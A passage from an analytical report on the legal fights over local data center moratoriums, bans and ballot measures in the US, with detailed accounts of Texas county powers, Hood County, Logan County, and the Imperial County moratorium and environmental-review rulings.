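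Many localities have not followed advice like this. Bommarito analyzed 348 moratorium texts, most of them about data centers, and found that 59% do not define the use they restrict and 77% contain no exemptions. In a checklist for officials, Bommarito recommends written findings about local conditions, a fixed end date and a work plan for the study. Bommarito also advises starting the work immediately, because a court will ask what the locality did with the time.

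Others concentrate on what to do during the pause. Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*, collected recommendations from 17 guides by governments, researchers and advocates. Among other things, localities should:

- end use by right for data centers and keep them in industrial zones, away from homes;
- regulate how constant a noise is as well as how loud it is;
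- refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements, and require developers to name the company that will use the site;
- make developers pay for any new power plants or lines they need;
- collect money in advance to restore the site if the owner abandons it.

Most of this assumes that data centers will be built somewhere in the locality. Smart Cities Dive reported that panelists at an August webinar co-hosted by the National League of Cities also said cities can welcome data centers and still protect residents.

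Advocacy groups are often less interested in accommodating data centers. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends a pause of at least 180 days, so that residents have time to take part, and notes that the process may end in a ban. Local Progress subtitled its memo a guide to "stopping, slowing, and restricting" data centers. Wanting a ban is not improper, but if a council cites these guides while telling a judge it has an open mind, a developer could use them to argue that the moratorium study was a pretext.

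### The votes of November 3

Voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026, according to a count by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

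Seventeen of the 27 approved measures were bans, five of them complete. The other 12 had narrow exceptions or covered only large centers, as Trenton's charter amendment did. Three places in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, chose to require a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The measures that failed included four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, that would have opened residential land to data centers.

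*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) puts the tally for the year to November 13 at 46 of 47 measures. More votes were scheduled for December, including on a 180-day moratorium in Hollis, Maine (December 8), and a ban on data centers of 25 MW or more in Mandan, North Dakota (December 15).

These results are lopsided enough that the opposition must be real, but they do not come from a random sample of towns. Byrne (2026) reported in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* that, as of September, citizens had put 31 of the 38 measures then listed for the year on the ballot by petition, and people organize petitions where they are already angry. Nine of the 40 results on November 3 were also on non-binding questions, which change no law.

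Voters who pass a local law by ballot measure are using the locality's power, so they cannot enact anything that state law or the Constitution forbids the council to enact. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) described a judge who let a referendum go forward but warned that a court could invalidate the result. A ballot measure may be harder to defend than an ordinance, because it can pass without the studies and findings that judges look for.

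A ban passed by voters can also be harder to undo. Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers in June, and Amy Wong, one of the organizers, told Governing that future councils "cannot overturn" the ban. That is hard to reconcile with the localities' argument that elected officials must be free to change their minds. If a later council wanted to allow a quiet, water-saving project, it would need the voters' approval first.

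### Suits by residents

Local governments also get sued for approving data centers. The biggest example is the Prince William Digital Gateway, a complex of 23 million square feet planned on 2,100 acres next to Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia. The county approved three rezonings for it in December 2023. Twelve residents, suing under the name of the Oak Valley Homeowners Association, challenged the rezonings and won in the county's circuit court in August 2025 (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project*).

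On March 31, 2026, the Court of Appeals of Virginia agreed that all three rezonings were void from the start because of faulty public notice rather than noise or water. Williams Mullen's *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026) explains that state law required two newspaper notices at least six days apart. The county did not meet this requirement, partly because its staff failed to answer the newspaper's request for confirmation. The county also held the hearing too soon after the last notice and had not made the proposed ordinances available to the public when the notices ran.

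The county and the developers argued that the residents clearly knew about the hearing. The court held that this did not matter because public notices protect the whole community, not just those who attend. It also found that at least one plaintiff could challenge each rezoning, based on specific harms such as noise, traffic, effects on wells and lost property value. Evidence of local harms can therefore help residents get into court even when they win on other grounds.

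Soisson (2026) reported in *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center* that QTS, one of the developers, dropped its appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court in July, which ended the project. The developers lost the project because of a missed newspaper notice, a larger setback than most moratoriums cause.

Some officials now face challenges from both developers and residents over the same project. In Trenton, a resident appealed the approval of Prologis's site plan in April 2026. The city kept issuing permits during the appeal, which it won in June. On November 9, six days after the vote, lawyers for residents demanded that the city revoke the project's zoning certificate. Prologis sued three days later. By November 17 the city had said it would defend the suit and was still considering the residents' demand, according to Giella. Revoking the certificate would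 strengthen Prologis's claim that the city took away a right it had already granted, but refusing could lead the residents to sue.

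## Whether the locality had the power to act

A local government can have good reasons for stopping a data center and still lose in court because its state never gave it the power to do so. Developers like this argument because it lets them skip most others, such as that a pause was unreasonable or that they had already earned a right to build. A measure that exceeds the locality's power (ultra vires) is void from the day it passed. The argument is strong against a Texas county, weak against most large cities, and somewhere in between for many other places.

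A developer who shows that a locality lacked the power to act usually wins a declaration that the measure is void, not money. In its suit against Hill County, RCM Hill needed its takings claims to ask for compensation. It named the three officials who voted for the moratorium as defendants partly because governmental immunity in Texas does not block a court order that stops officials from acting without legal authority.

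### How an ultra vires claim works

A court first looks for a grant of power, which may be in the state constitution, a zoning statute or the locality's charter. The locality has to point to a particular provision, because wanting to protect residents does not give it the power to act.

The court then asks whether that provision covers what the locality did. This is often hard to decide because a zoning statute may explain how to adopt and amend rules without mentioning a pause. In 2001, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled against Hellam Township, which had paused some residential projects while it revised its plans. The court held that the power to suspend development was separate from the power to zone, and that the legislature had not granted it. In 1976, however, Minnesota's highest court upheld a short pause that a town had adopted in good faith while it prepared new zoning.

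A locality's power to impose a permanent ban can be easier to defend than its power to impose a temporary pause. Zoning ordinarily involves deciding which uses a district allows, but it may not include refusing to process applications.

If the provision is still unclear, the court applies the state's rule for doubtful cases. Under the narrow rule, known as Dillon's Rule, the court resolves doubt against the locality. Home rule largely reverses this, and Texas courts expect the legislature to make any prohibition on a home-rule city unmistakably clear. A Texas county, by contrast, needs a law that permits what it wants to do. So if Texas law does not mention data center moratoriums, that helps a home-rule city and hurts a county.

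Texas once let counties adopt home-rule charters, but it repealed the provision in 1969.

RCM Hill also used the ultra vires argument to explain why it had not asked Hill County for a waiver. The company reasoned that if the commissioners had no power to adopt the moratorium, they had no power to grant exceptions to it. The explanation matters because judges often tell developers to finish the local process before suing.

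### The rule for Texas counties

The National Association of Counties, in NACo's *County Government Overview*, puts Texas counties in its most restrictive category. The Texas Supreme Court set out the rule in *Foster v. City of Waco* (1923). As RCM Hill quotes it, a local body of this kind has only:

- the powers that the law grants in express words;
- those "necessarily or fairly implied" in the express powers, or incidental to them;
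- those essential to its declared purposes, "not simply convenient, but indispensable."

If there is a "fair, reasonable, substantial doubt" that a power exists, the court denies it.

*Foster* concerned a city, but in *State v. Hollins* (2020) the same court applied the rule to a county official. Chris Hollins, the clerk of Harris County, planned to send a mail-ballot application to every registered voter under 65, though only a fraction of them could legally vote by mail. The state sued, and the trial court refused to stop the mailing. The Election Code did not expressly allow the mailing, so the question was whether it did so by implication, the Supreme Court justices wrote in their opinion on the Texas Courts website. They held that the code did not authorize the mailing and reversed the trial court, according to Justia's summary of the case.

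A county could try to distinguish *Hollins*. The justices were interpreting a detailed election code and worried that one clerk would undermine uniform elections across the state. Land use varies more from place to place, so there is less reason to insist on uniformity. But the rule in the opinion is about county powers in general, so this distinction probably would not help a county much. Officials who want a one-year pause to study data centers would still have to show that some power the legislature gave them cannot work without it, however convenient the pause may be.

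### The attorney general's opinion on solar farms

The closest official analysis of a county moratorium concerns solar farms. In 2023, Franklin County, Texas, considered halting the siting, construction and operation of large solar facilities. The county attorney had advised the commissioners that they lacked the authority, but asked the Texas Attorney General for an opinion. Provisional Attorney General Angela Colmenero answered in *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023) that a court would likely find the measure unenforceable under the laws the county had cited.

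Colmenero found no statute that specifically authorized a solar moratorium. The county relied partly on its "general control" over roads, but the Texas Supreme Court had limited that phrase to public travel. Commissioners can regulate traffic, set load limits with the state's agreement and require a bond from a company moving overweight loads, but they cannot use those powers to stop construction beside the road.

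The county also relied on a health law under which commissioners "may enforce any law that is reasonably necessary to protect the public health." Colmenero read this as letting a county enforce existing health rules but not write new ones, because the legislature used the words "make and enforce" in another statute when it wanted to give counties both powers over road rules.

The same reasoning applies to data centers because neither law treats them differently from solar farms.

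The attorney general's opinion does not bind a court, however. In The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms* (2023), Gary Smith, a lawyer for Franklin County residents suing to stop solar projects, said it had "no legal effect whatsoever" and that a properly drafted moratorium could still be enforceable. But judges often find such opinions persuasive, and, perhaps more tellingly, the counties' own association accepts this one. The Texas Association of Counties' *Can a county adopt and enforce a moratorium regarding commercial solar projects?* (2024) answers its title question "No."

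In *Machines Fight Back* (2026), K&L Gates calls a county's lack of authority "the principal and perhaps the strongest line of attack" for developers in Texas. The firm has an interest in saying so, but it seems right on this point.

### What a county can still argue

Colmenero addressed only the road and health provisions and expressly left open the question of a county's other regulatory powers, so the next county to try a moratorium would probably rely on one of those powers.

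Subdivision rules are one possible source of county power. When an owner divides land outside a city, the county reviews the layout, including roads and drainage. This gives officials some control over a campus that a developer plans to split into lots, but much less over a single tract with one owner. Even when the county does review a layout, it has to judge it by its written standards.

Some Texas counties, mainly those with large populations and those that border them, can also adopt a fire code for commercial buildings outside cities. Such a code could matter for a site with large batteries and diesel tanks. The county can use it to demand safer plans, but a developer that meets the code can build, regardless of how much water or power the site will use.

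Road powers are also useful to a county because a data center can take years to build and needs many heavy deliveries. The county can require a permit where a new driveway meets a county road. The health law might help with sewage or another hazard that existing rules cover, but neither it nor the road powers let a county stop a whole industry.

RCM Hill anticipated most of these arguments. It argues in its complaint that authority over roads, subdivisions and county business does not "necessarily imply" the power to impose a countywide halt, because a county can do all those jobs without one. This is hard to answer, since a road department, for example, can review driveways while construction continues elsewhere.

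A county would have a better chance with a much narrower pause. Colmenero noted that a moratorium usually suspends an existing approval process and that Franklin County had not specified which of its processes it would suspend. A county rewriting its subdivision rules could argue that it may briefly stop accepting applications under the old ones. It would still have to meet any state deadlines for acting on applications, and a developer that needed no subdivision approval could keep building. Hill County had no zoning or building permits, so it could have suspended very little this way.

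### Hood County's watershed law

Developers have proposed eight data centers on more than 7,600 acres in Hood County, a rural county of 62,000 people about an hour southwest of Fort Worth. Unlike most Texas counties, Hood County can cite a 1999 state law to argue that it has the power to act. The law gives it special powers to protect the watershed that feeds Lake Granbury and the Brazos River, according to The Texas Tribune. The commissioners were already using that law to review developers' concept plans, which are early outlines of a project.

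In February 2026, Commissioner Dave Eagle proposed a six-month moratorium on new industrial development and argued that the watershed law allowed it. On the day of the vote, State Senator Paul Bettencourt asked Attorney General Ken Paxton to investigate counties seeking moratoriums and to explore legal action. The commissioners rejected the proposal 3-2, and again by the same margin on February 24. They also told staff to ask Paxton whether the watershed law would permit a temporary halt.

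Eagle had a stronger argument than Hill County because it began with an express grant of power. But a power to protect a watershed covers drainage and runoff more naturally than noise or demand on the electric grid. A moratorium on all new industry would also have stopped projects that posed little threat to the lake. Eagle would have had a stronger case for a pause limited to projects with a plausible effect on the watershed.

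The commissioners unanimously adopted stricter development rules in March instead of a moratorium. The rules required developers to disclose more about water, energy and drainage, and lowered the share of a property that buildings and pavement could cover from 50% to 10%. Matt Long, a member of the county's development commission who helped write the rules, admitted that the strategy was to make them strict enough to keep any more data centers from coming.

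That admission could hurt the county in court, but the rule is less drastic than Long hoped. Ten percent of the 862-acre Fort Spunky project site is still about 86 acres, enough for a very large data center. A pavement limit is also easier to connect to watershed protection than a general pause, because pavement increases runoff.

The lawsuit over Fort Spunky may test the limits of the watershed law anyway. The commissioners approved the project's concept plan but revoked the approval 3-2 after a local utility board refused to supply water. The developer, Pacifico Energy, sued about three weeks later. The company says the county had no power to deny the project over water concerns, and is seeking at least $250,000. The suit was still open in early June.

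### The ruling on automatic approval

Hood County commissioners had twice put off voting on the concept plans for two other projects, Project Red and Project Yellow, which together would cover 677 acres. The developers, National CRE Holdings and Greenland Capital, argued that state law gave the county 30 days to act on a development plan and that their plans were automatically approved when the county missed that deadline.

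District Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed the companies' claims in mid-July, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). The county had argued that a concept plan was not a "development plan" under the statute. The statute's definition includes preliminary plats, site plans, general plans and land development applications, so the companies' reading was plausible. Bufkin dismissed the case with prejudice, which prevents the companies from bringing the same claims again.

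Laura Crawford, who helped found a group opposing the projects, called the decision "a big win". KTTZ described it as reinforcing the county's authority to review large developments, which slightly overstates the ruling. Bufkin granted a plea to the jurisdiction, an argument that a court cannot hear a claim. The county may keep reviewing the plans for now, but the ruling does not establish that it may refuse them, much less that it may adopt a moratorium. Texas Policy Research, a think tank that favors limited government, also reads the decision narrowly in *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*, which reports that the developers have appealed to the state's Second Court of Appeals.

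The county's winning argument could cause it trouble later, because if the deadline law doesn't cover concept plans, the county needs another source for its power to require them. It cites Chapter 231 of the Local Government Code, which gives certain counties planning powers. Ryan Hughes, whose company is developing the 2,100-acre Comanche Circle project, said in an April letter that Hood County had no power to require a concept plan. The commissioners approved Comanche Circle 3-1 in June (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County approves Comanche Circle data center without conditions after contentious meeting*). That left Hughes with little reason to take the objection to court.

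### Counties that can zone

Illinois counties have zoning power, so a claim that one acted ultra vires has to rest on something narrower than a lack of that power. On November 6, 2026, Circuit Judge Adam Giganti dismissed a challenge to Sangamon County's approval of a data center. He wrote that the county board has authority over matters "including zoning, public health and building safety" (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses county’s first data center lawsuit*). But the power to approve or refuse a project does not necessarily include the power to stop considering projects for a year.

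Neighboring Logan County tried this in May, when its board adopted a 12-month moratorium in response to Hut 8's plans for a $5 billion data center near the village of Latham. About a month later the state's attorney, who is the county's legal adviser as well as its prosecutor, declared the moratorium invalid. According to the headline of WAND-TV's *State's attorney*, it was "not valid under zoning rules", which suggests that the board had some zoning power but did not use it correctly.

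A judge might have disagreed with the state's attorney. But a county can hardly defend a moratorium that its own lawyer has rejected, so the opinion had much the same effect as a ruling, without Hut 8 needing to win a lawsuit. The board was soon on track to consider the company's applications, possibly in August, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*.

The company could also bypass the county if the village of Latham annexed the site, which is two miles west of the village. Latham's five-member board would then take control of the 500 MW project, according to *End run for data center developer* (Olsen, 2026). By July 28, the annexation and zoning request did not appear to have enough votes, and the village had canceled its August 3 meeting (Olsen, *Future uncertain for Logan County data center*, 2026).

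Annexation can matter as much as the county's legal powers. A county moratorium has little effect if a neighboring village annexes the site for the tax revenue. In Hood County, the city of Granbury annexed the land for one of the eight projects. In Texas, however, annexation moves a developer from a county with few land-use powers to a city that can zone.

### Missouri and Maryland

After data center legislation failed in Missouri, communities there were left with "hastily called moratoriums" and divisive local elections, according to KXCV's *'They're already here'* (2026). In the Springfield and Greene County case, a judge denied an injunction in November. That alone does not settle whether a Missouri locality may adopt a moratorium, because a judge can refuse an injunction without deciding what powers the local government has, such as when the plaintiff has not shown urgent harm that money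 could not repair. The two places could also have different powers, because only Springfield has a home-rule charter.

Voters can also lack the power to act. In June 2026, a state judge agreed with developers that a zone for data center development in Frederick County, Maryland, could not go to a referendum, because under the county charter an ordinance is not a law subject to referendum (Berg, 2026, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*).

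The charter decides what voters may review, so the distinction matters even though people usually think of ordinances as local laws. Here the limit protected a local decision that developers liked. In Trenton, Ohio, voters amended the charter itself, so this objection would not work against their ban, though Prologis has other objections.

### When a state takes the power back

A state can withdraw most of the powers it has given its localities. In 2025, West Virginia exempted state-certified data center projects from local zoning, noise and lighting rules. The law may have left a county there with no authority over a project it could previously regulate.

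A state can also take away a locality's power to impose moratoriums but leave its power to ban. New Jersey law forbids moratoriums on development applications unless a health professional finds a clear, imminent danger to residents, and even then limits them to six months. The rule was meant to prevent delays, but it probably helps explain why New Jersey towns passed permanent bans without first adopting moratoriums.

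Texas has a broader law limiting local business regulation. In 2024 the law firm Baker Botts told clients that cities and counties had to comply with the law while a constitutional challenge to it was pending, and that businesses could sue them if they did not. Laws of this kind matter more to cities than to counties, because a Texas county usually loses on the earlier question of whether it had the power to make the rule, before a court considers whether state law overrides it.

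When the Texas Legislature meets in 2027, it could let counties pause large projects, perhaps with a time limit and an exemption for pending applications, or it could forbid such pauses. Bettencourt opposes what he calls "a crazy patchwork quilt" of county rules. Hood County's commissioners asked Governor Greg Abbott to call a special session on the industry's water and power demands. Texas Policy Research wants lawmakers to clarify how planning powers, subdivision rules and vested rights fit together before they consider giving counties more authority.

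Clearer rules would help both sides, but the think tank is too quick to suggest that existing remedies may be enough. It mentions nuisance suits, in which neighbors sue over serious interference with their property. Neighbors generally file these suits after a data center starts making noise, when moving it is no longer realistic.

### Whether federal law overrides local decisions

As of early December 2026, no federal statute appears to give data centers a general exemption from local zoning. RCM Hill's complaint is some evidence of this, because its lawyers had every reason to cite such a law but based their federal claims on the Constitution and Section 1983. The federal orders on permitting and grid connections do not create such an exemption either.

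Congress could probably limit local power to block data centers, because they serve customers across state lines. A 1996 law already limits local control over cell towers. Localities keep their zoning authority but must decide on applications within a reasonable time, explain refusals in writing and avoid rules that effectively prohibit wireless service. A similar law for data centers would rule out many bans and long moratoriums but still let towns regulate noise and setbacks.

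Federal preemption of local siting is so far only a proposal, and the best-known effort to override state AI laws mostly excludes it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would preempt many of those laws. The order exempted state laws on data center infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms. Such legislation might do little to help a developer facing a local ban, since a faster permitting process can still end in a refusal.

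## Whether the pause was properly adopted and justified

A city or county with the power to pause development can still lose in court if it uses that power incorrectly. States have rules on public notice, hearings, written reasons, the number of votes needed and how long a pause may last. Vorys' *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development* lists missing notice, hearings and findings among the grounds for challenging a moratorium. A developer who wins on these grounds usually gets less than one who shows that the locality had no power to impose a pause, because officials may be able to correct the mistake and vote again.

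The rules for moratoriums vary a lot by state. In September 2026, the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, approved a 120-day moratorium 3-2 (Casanova, 2026, *Pima County supervisors approve data center moratorium*). That vote would not have been enough to pass an emergency moratorium in California. The developer suing Chatham County, North Carolina, says the county violated the state's statute on moratoriums (Dixon, 2026, *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium*).

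### California's emergency statute

A California county normally has to give notice and hold hearings before it changes its zoning. Section 65858 of the state's Government Code lets a city or county skip those steps and prohibit a use immediately, if the use may conflict with new rules that officials are studying or soon intend to study. The text published by FindLaw sets these conditions:

- Four-fifths of the legislative body must vote for the moratorium and for each extension. On a five-member board, that means four votes.
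- The moratorium lasts 45 days. After notice and a hearing, the body can extend it by 10 months and 15 days, and later by another year. If it gave notice and held a hearing before the original vote, it can instead adopt a single extension of 22 months and 15 days. The maximum is about two years either way.
- In the ordinance itself, the body must find that public health, safety or welfare faces a "current and immediate threat", and that approving more permits or other entitlements "would result in that threat". Extensions need these findings too, and those that block multifamily housing need several more.
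- Ten days before the moratorium or an extension expires, the body must publish a report on what it has done about the problem.
- After a moratorium ends, the body can adopt another only in response to different circumstances.

The California Attorney General (2023) wrote in a letter about housing projects that an urgency ordinance without the required findings is invalid as a matter of law.

When a developer challenges the findings, the judge decides whether the facts stated in the ordinance could amount to an emergency, not whether they are true. In 1997 an appeals court upheld a freeze in Sutter County, where development agreements were about to take effect and could have transformed the county before voters had a say. The California Court of Appeal (2019) struck down a freeze on charter schools in Huntington Park. The city had cited "numerous inquiries and requests" to open such schools,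 which showed interest in opening them but not that the schools would hurt anyone.

### Imperial County approves a project, then freezes it

Imperial County is a desert farming region on the Mexican border. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, led by Huntington Beach lawyer Sebastian Rucci, wants to build a 330 MW AI data center there. At nearly a million square feet, it would be the largest in the state. It would have its own substation, batteries and natural gas generators, use about 750,000 gallons of water a day and sit directly beside a residential neighborhood, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026).

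The county has allowed data centers by right in its industrial zones since 2017. In September 2025 its planning director confirmed in writing that the use fit the site's zoning. The company says it spent more than $5 million on engineering and design in reliance on such confirmations (Rucci, 2026, *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief*).

On April 7, 2026, after four hours of public testimony, the supervisors voted 4-1 to merge five parcels into one 75-acre site. *Huge data center project advances in Southern California* (Fox, 2026) described much of the testimony as impassioned. The merger mattered because the planned buildings crossed property lines, but it was not a final approval. Supervisor John Hawk pointed out that the developer still had to find power and water, according to KPBS's *Imperial County supervisors clear path for massive data center complex* (2026).

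Six weeks later Supervisor Jesus Escobar, who had voted for the merger, asked the board to change its rules so it could reopen the vote. He said he wanted to "put the data center at this specific location to rest". The county's lawyer, Geoffrey Holbrook, warned that the rule change would conflict with a county ordinance and perhaps with state law.

On June 16 the supervisors instead voted unanimously for a 45-day moratorium on pending and future data center projects, which inewsource (2026) described as a surprise. Holbrook told them that, as far as he knew, no pending application had vested rights. Rucci said the vote showed "that things can change even after 18 months of effort."

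On July 14 the board again voted unanimously, extending the freeze to June 2027 by adding the 10 months and 15 days the statute allows. Salata (2026) reported that staff could keep processing applications but could not issue approvals. A new advisory board was to recommend zoning and building policies by January 2027.

### The developer's arguments

Rucci sued on June 22 as both the company's lawyer and its managing member. He asked for a writ of mandate, a court order that makes a public body follow the law, and did not ask for damages.

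Rucci mainly objected to the supervisors' wording. They had written that the county was "aware of concerns regarding adverse effects" of data centers near homes and schools, and that permits "may result" in projects that conflicted with the rules under study. He argued that concerns are not a threat, and that the statute requires a finding of what approvals would do, not what they may do.

He also argued that the emergency was a pretext. The county's code lets 225 other industrial uses, including asphalt and fertilizer plants, go right up to a residential property line. His building would be 191 feet from the nearest homes' property lines, behind a 20-foot berm, with the mechanical equipment more than 1,000 feet from any residence. This reasonably addresses concerns about proximity alone, but it does little to address how a 330 MW project would affect air quality, water or the grid.

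Rucci was less convincing when he said his was the only data center application in the county, so the moratorium must have targeted him. inewsource reported that other developers had submitted proposals for industrial land there.

The petition also challenged the freeze on applications the county had already accepted as complete. Rucci relied on *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court* (Sills, 1999), an appeals court opinion that he read as letting a locality suspend approvals but not the processing of applications. Under that reading, the county seems to have been careful, because its ordinance expressly let staff continue processing.

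Rucci's argument about deadlines was probably stronger. California's Permit Streamlining Act limits how long an agency can take to decide on a complete application, and he cited a 1989 case for the rule that a moratorium does not suspend that deadline. He also quoted Nathan George, an outside lawyer for the county, who had told a public workshop in March that the ordinances in place when an agency accepts an application as complete continue to govern the project.

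George then had to defend the moratorium at the July 28 hearing. Judge Jeffrey Jones of the county's Superior Court asked him where the serious risk to residents was, according to Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze*. The county answered that it wanted to study data centers further and knew the community was concerned.

### The ruling of August 21

Jones ruled for the company three and a half weeks later, in Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026). A week earlier, Arnold & Porter had reported that no developer's challenge to a moratorium had reached a decision on the merits, so this was probably one of the first such decisions.

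Jones found two faults in the June ordinance. The supervisors had declared a current and immediate threat, but the only reason they gave was a possible conflict with future rules. They also did not say what the harm was or how the pending permits would cause it. Jones did not require them to repeat the statute word for word, but he could not find the required link between approvals and harm in the ordinance.

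The July extension was better justified. The supervisors found that approvals "would result" in conflicting development, that several by-right applications were pending, and that staff would otherwise issue the permits administratively. Jones accepted all of this, including that development was imminent. But the supervisors still referred only to "concerns" and "potential harms", and a conflict with rules that do not exist yet is not in itself a threat to health, safety or welfare.

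In Imperial County, Judge Jones faulted the supervisors for not stating specific facts to support the data center freeze. "The problem here is not the truth of the County's findings," he wrote, adding that he would not have reweighed such facts if the supervisors had stated them. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reported in September that the county had not provided enough evidence of a threat, but the missing facts were a more basic problem than insufficient evidence.

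The county had three weeks between the petition and the extension to fix this, and the petition specified what was missing. The county did not fix it, possibly because it was defending the same project's exemption from environmental review in another case, where a finding that the data center would pollute the air or keep people awake would have been awkward.

Jones granted the petition and said the court would direct the county to set aside both ordinances and stop enforcing them. He refused to order the county to process the company's applications in any particular way, because the company had not established the facts needed for that. He also did not decide which zoning rules apply to the applications, whether the moratorium improperly targeted the project, or whether the county had violated the Permit Streamlining Act. The decision was tentative in form, and Jones told the company to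 draft the judgment.

The county responded before the judgment. On August 28 Imperial County (2026) said it respected the ruling, and three days later it announced that staff were writing a new moratorium to address the judge's objections. The county was still working on one on September 22, according to Dodd.

The statute limits repeat moratoriums, so a better-worded one may not be enough. The company could argue that a new moratorium would respond to the same circumstances as the old one. The county could answer that the limit applies after a moratorium ends, and that one a court has set aside as invalid should not count. Jones did not discuss this. Amending the zoning code through the normal process would be safer, because it does not require an emergency, though it takes longer.

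### The environmental ruling of September 9

Less than three weeks after the company's victory, another judge of the same court overturned the April lot merger. Judge L. Brooks Anderholt ruled on September 9 that the county had illegally shielded the project from environmental review (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*).

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they use their discretion to approve it. It exempts "ministerial" approvals, in which staff only check plans against fixed standards. Rucci had designed the project to need only ministerial approvals, and the county accepted this, treating the grading permit and other parts of the project separately. The City of Imperial and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, both sued.

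Anderholt held that the county first had to consider the project as a whole. "Agencies may not divide one integrated development into smaller pieces to avoid environmental review," he wrote. He found that the record supported a "fair argument" that the whole project might significantly affect the environment, which is enough under CEQA to require a full environmental impact report.

One judge found that the county had failed to identify any threat from data centers, while another found enough signs of harm to require a long study of one data center. The rulings are compatible because the tests are different. CEQA requires a study when a project *may* have significant effects, and the judge looks for signs of them in the whole record. A moratorium needs a finding, stated in the ordinance itself, that approvals *would* cause an immediate threat.

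Rucci said he would ask for a new trial and appeal if he did not get one. The company had already objected to a tentative version of the ruling. The Sierra Club and City of Imperial said the objections repeated earlier arguments, and the judge did not change the result. Rucci also said he was looking at sites with no homes nearby.

### How the company can win and still not build

The moratorium ruling removed a prohibition but did not give the company a permit. Unless the company gets Anderholt's ruling reversed, it cannot build at the current site until the county completes an environmental impact report and approves the lot merger again. Lawyers and advocates on the winning side told KPBS that the county would essentially have to start over.

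Such a report can easily take a year, about as long as the moratorium would have lasted. The county therefore gets most of the time it wanted, at least for this project, and can use it to adopt new zoning rules through the ordinary process. The company would then argue that the old rules still protect its applications, and Jones left that question open.

The company also needs water, which even a complete win against the moratorium would not have provided. The Imperial Irrigation District, which supplies the region's water and power, turned down its request on May 1, according to Western Water's *Data center water fight heads to Imperial County court* (2026). The company sued in June for 260 million gallons of Colorado River water a year, roughly what 7,300 county residents use. It had promised since December to use recycled wastewater instead, and says it turned to the river as a "last resort"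 after two cities backed out of talks.

### The retaliation claim against the City of Imperial

The company sued the City of Imperial in federal court about five months before the moratorium, and its suit depends more on officials' motives than on the procedure they followed. The company had applied to the city in March 2025 and formally turned to the county that July, after what it calls "much delay". Arnold & Porter cite the suit as their only example of a developer bringing a First Amendment claim, in this case for alleged retaliation by municipal officials.

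The First Amendment protects the rights to speak and to petition the government, so officials may not punish a company for criticizing or suing them. A plaintiff generally must show that its activity was protected, that officials responded in a way that would discourage an ordinary person from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial reason for the response. An official act can be unlawful retaliation even if officials followed all the notice and voting rules.

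A retaliatory motive is hard to prove when officials have another obvious reason to act, such as residents' opposition to a huge data center next door. Winning the environmental case should also help the city by making its opposition to the project look reasonable rather than vindictive. As of mid-August, no court had ruled on the merits of the retaliation claim.

### Emergency legislation in Urbana, Ohio

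Thor Equities' federal suit against Urbana also concerns an emergency procedure, but these procedures work differently in Ohio. Arnold & Porter lists it among suits alleging that a moratorium did not meet notice-and-hearing or "emergency legislation" requirements.

Under Ohio's general rules for cities, which a city's charter can change, most ordinances take effect after 30 days, and voters can use that time to petition for a referendum. A council can make an ordinance effective immediately by a two-thirds vote if it explains why this is necessary for public peace, health or safety. Ohio courts have generally let councils judge whether an emergency exists, but they expect the council to give a real reason rather than just declare one.

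A defective emergency finding voids a moratorium in California, but in Ohio it may only delay the moratorium by a month and give voters a chance to reject it. That would not help Thor much, since Thor itself says the city's public has turned against the project. A failure to hold a required hearing could be more serious, because it might invalidate the moratorium itself.

Thor also says Urbana denied its application. If that denial stands, ending the moratorium would not get the data center built, much as in Imperial County. The court had not ruled on the merits by August 14.

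### What would count as an emergency in California

Jones's decision applies two appeals court decisions that bind California's trial courts. His own decision does not bind other judges, but it is specific enough to guide a county lawyer. The table applies his reasoning to findings a county might make. The wording is illustrative, though all the rows except the last two resemble findings that courts have already considered.

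| Finding in the ordinance | Enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Residents are worried about data centers near homes and schools. | No | It reports a concern without naming a harm. |
| Many developers have asked about building data centers. | No | Interest in a use is not a threat, as in Huntington Park. |
| New permits may conflict with rules the county is studying. | No | The conflict is only possible, and it is not a harm to health, safety or welfare. |
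| Staff will soon have to issue permits that would conflict with those rules. | No | The permits are imminent, but the harm is still missing. |
| Staff will soon have to issue permits for generators that would expose nearby homes to unsafe levels of exhaust, and the code gives them no way to require controls. | Probably | It names a harm, says how approvals would cause it and explains why the county cannot wait. |
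| Cooling fans at a project due for a permit next month would exceed safe nighttime noise levels in nearby bedrooms. | Probably | The harm is specific and would follow from the approval. |

The last two are not hard to write if they are true. A county would need some basis for them, such as an engineer's noise estimate or the developer's own emissions figures, but a judge would not hold a trial over whether the estimate was right. This standard is fairly lenient toward local governments, which makes Imperial County's failure to name a single harm more surprising.

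The environmental ruling may make it harder for Imperial County to pass the test now. As long as Rucci's project needs an environmental impact report before it can be approved, the county will struggle to argue that a permit for it is an immediate threat. The county would have a stronger argument if it relied on the other by-right applications, provided any of them are close to approval.

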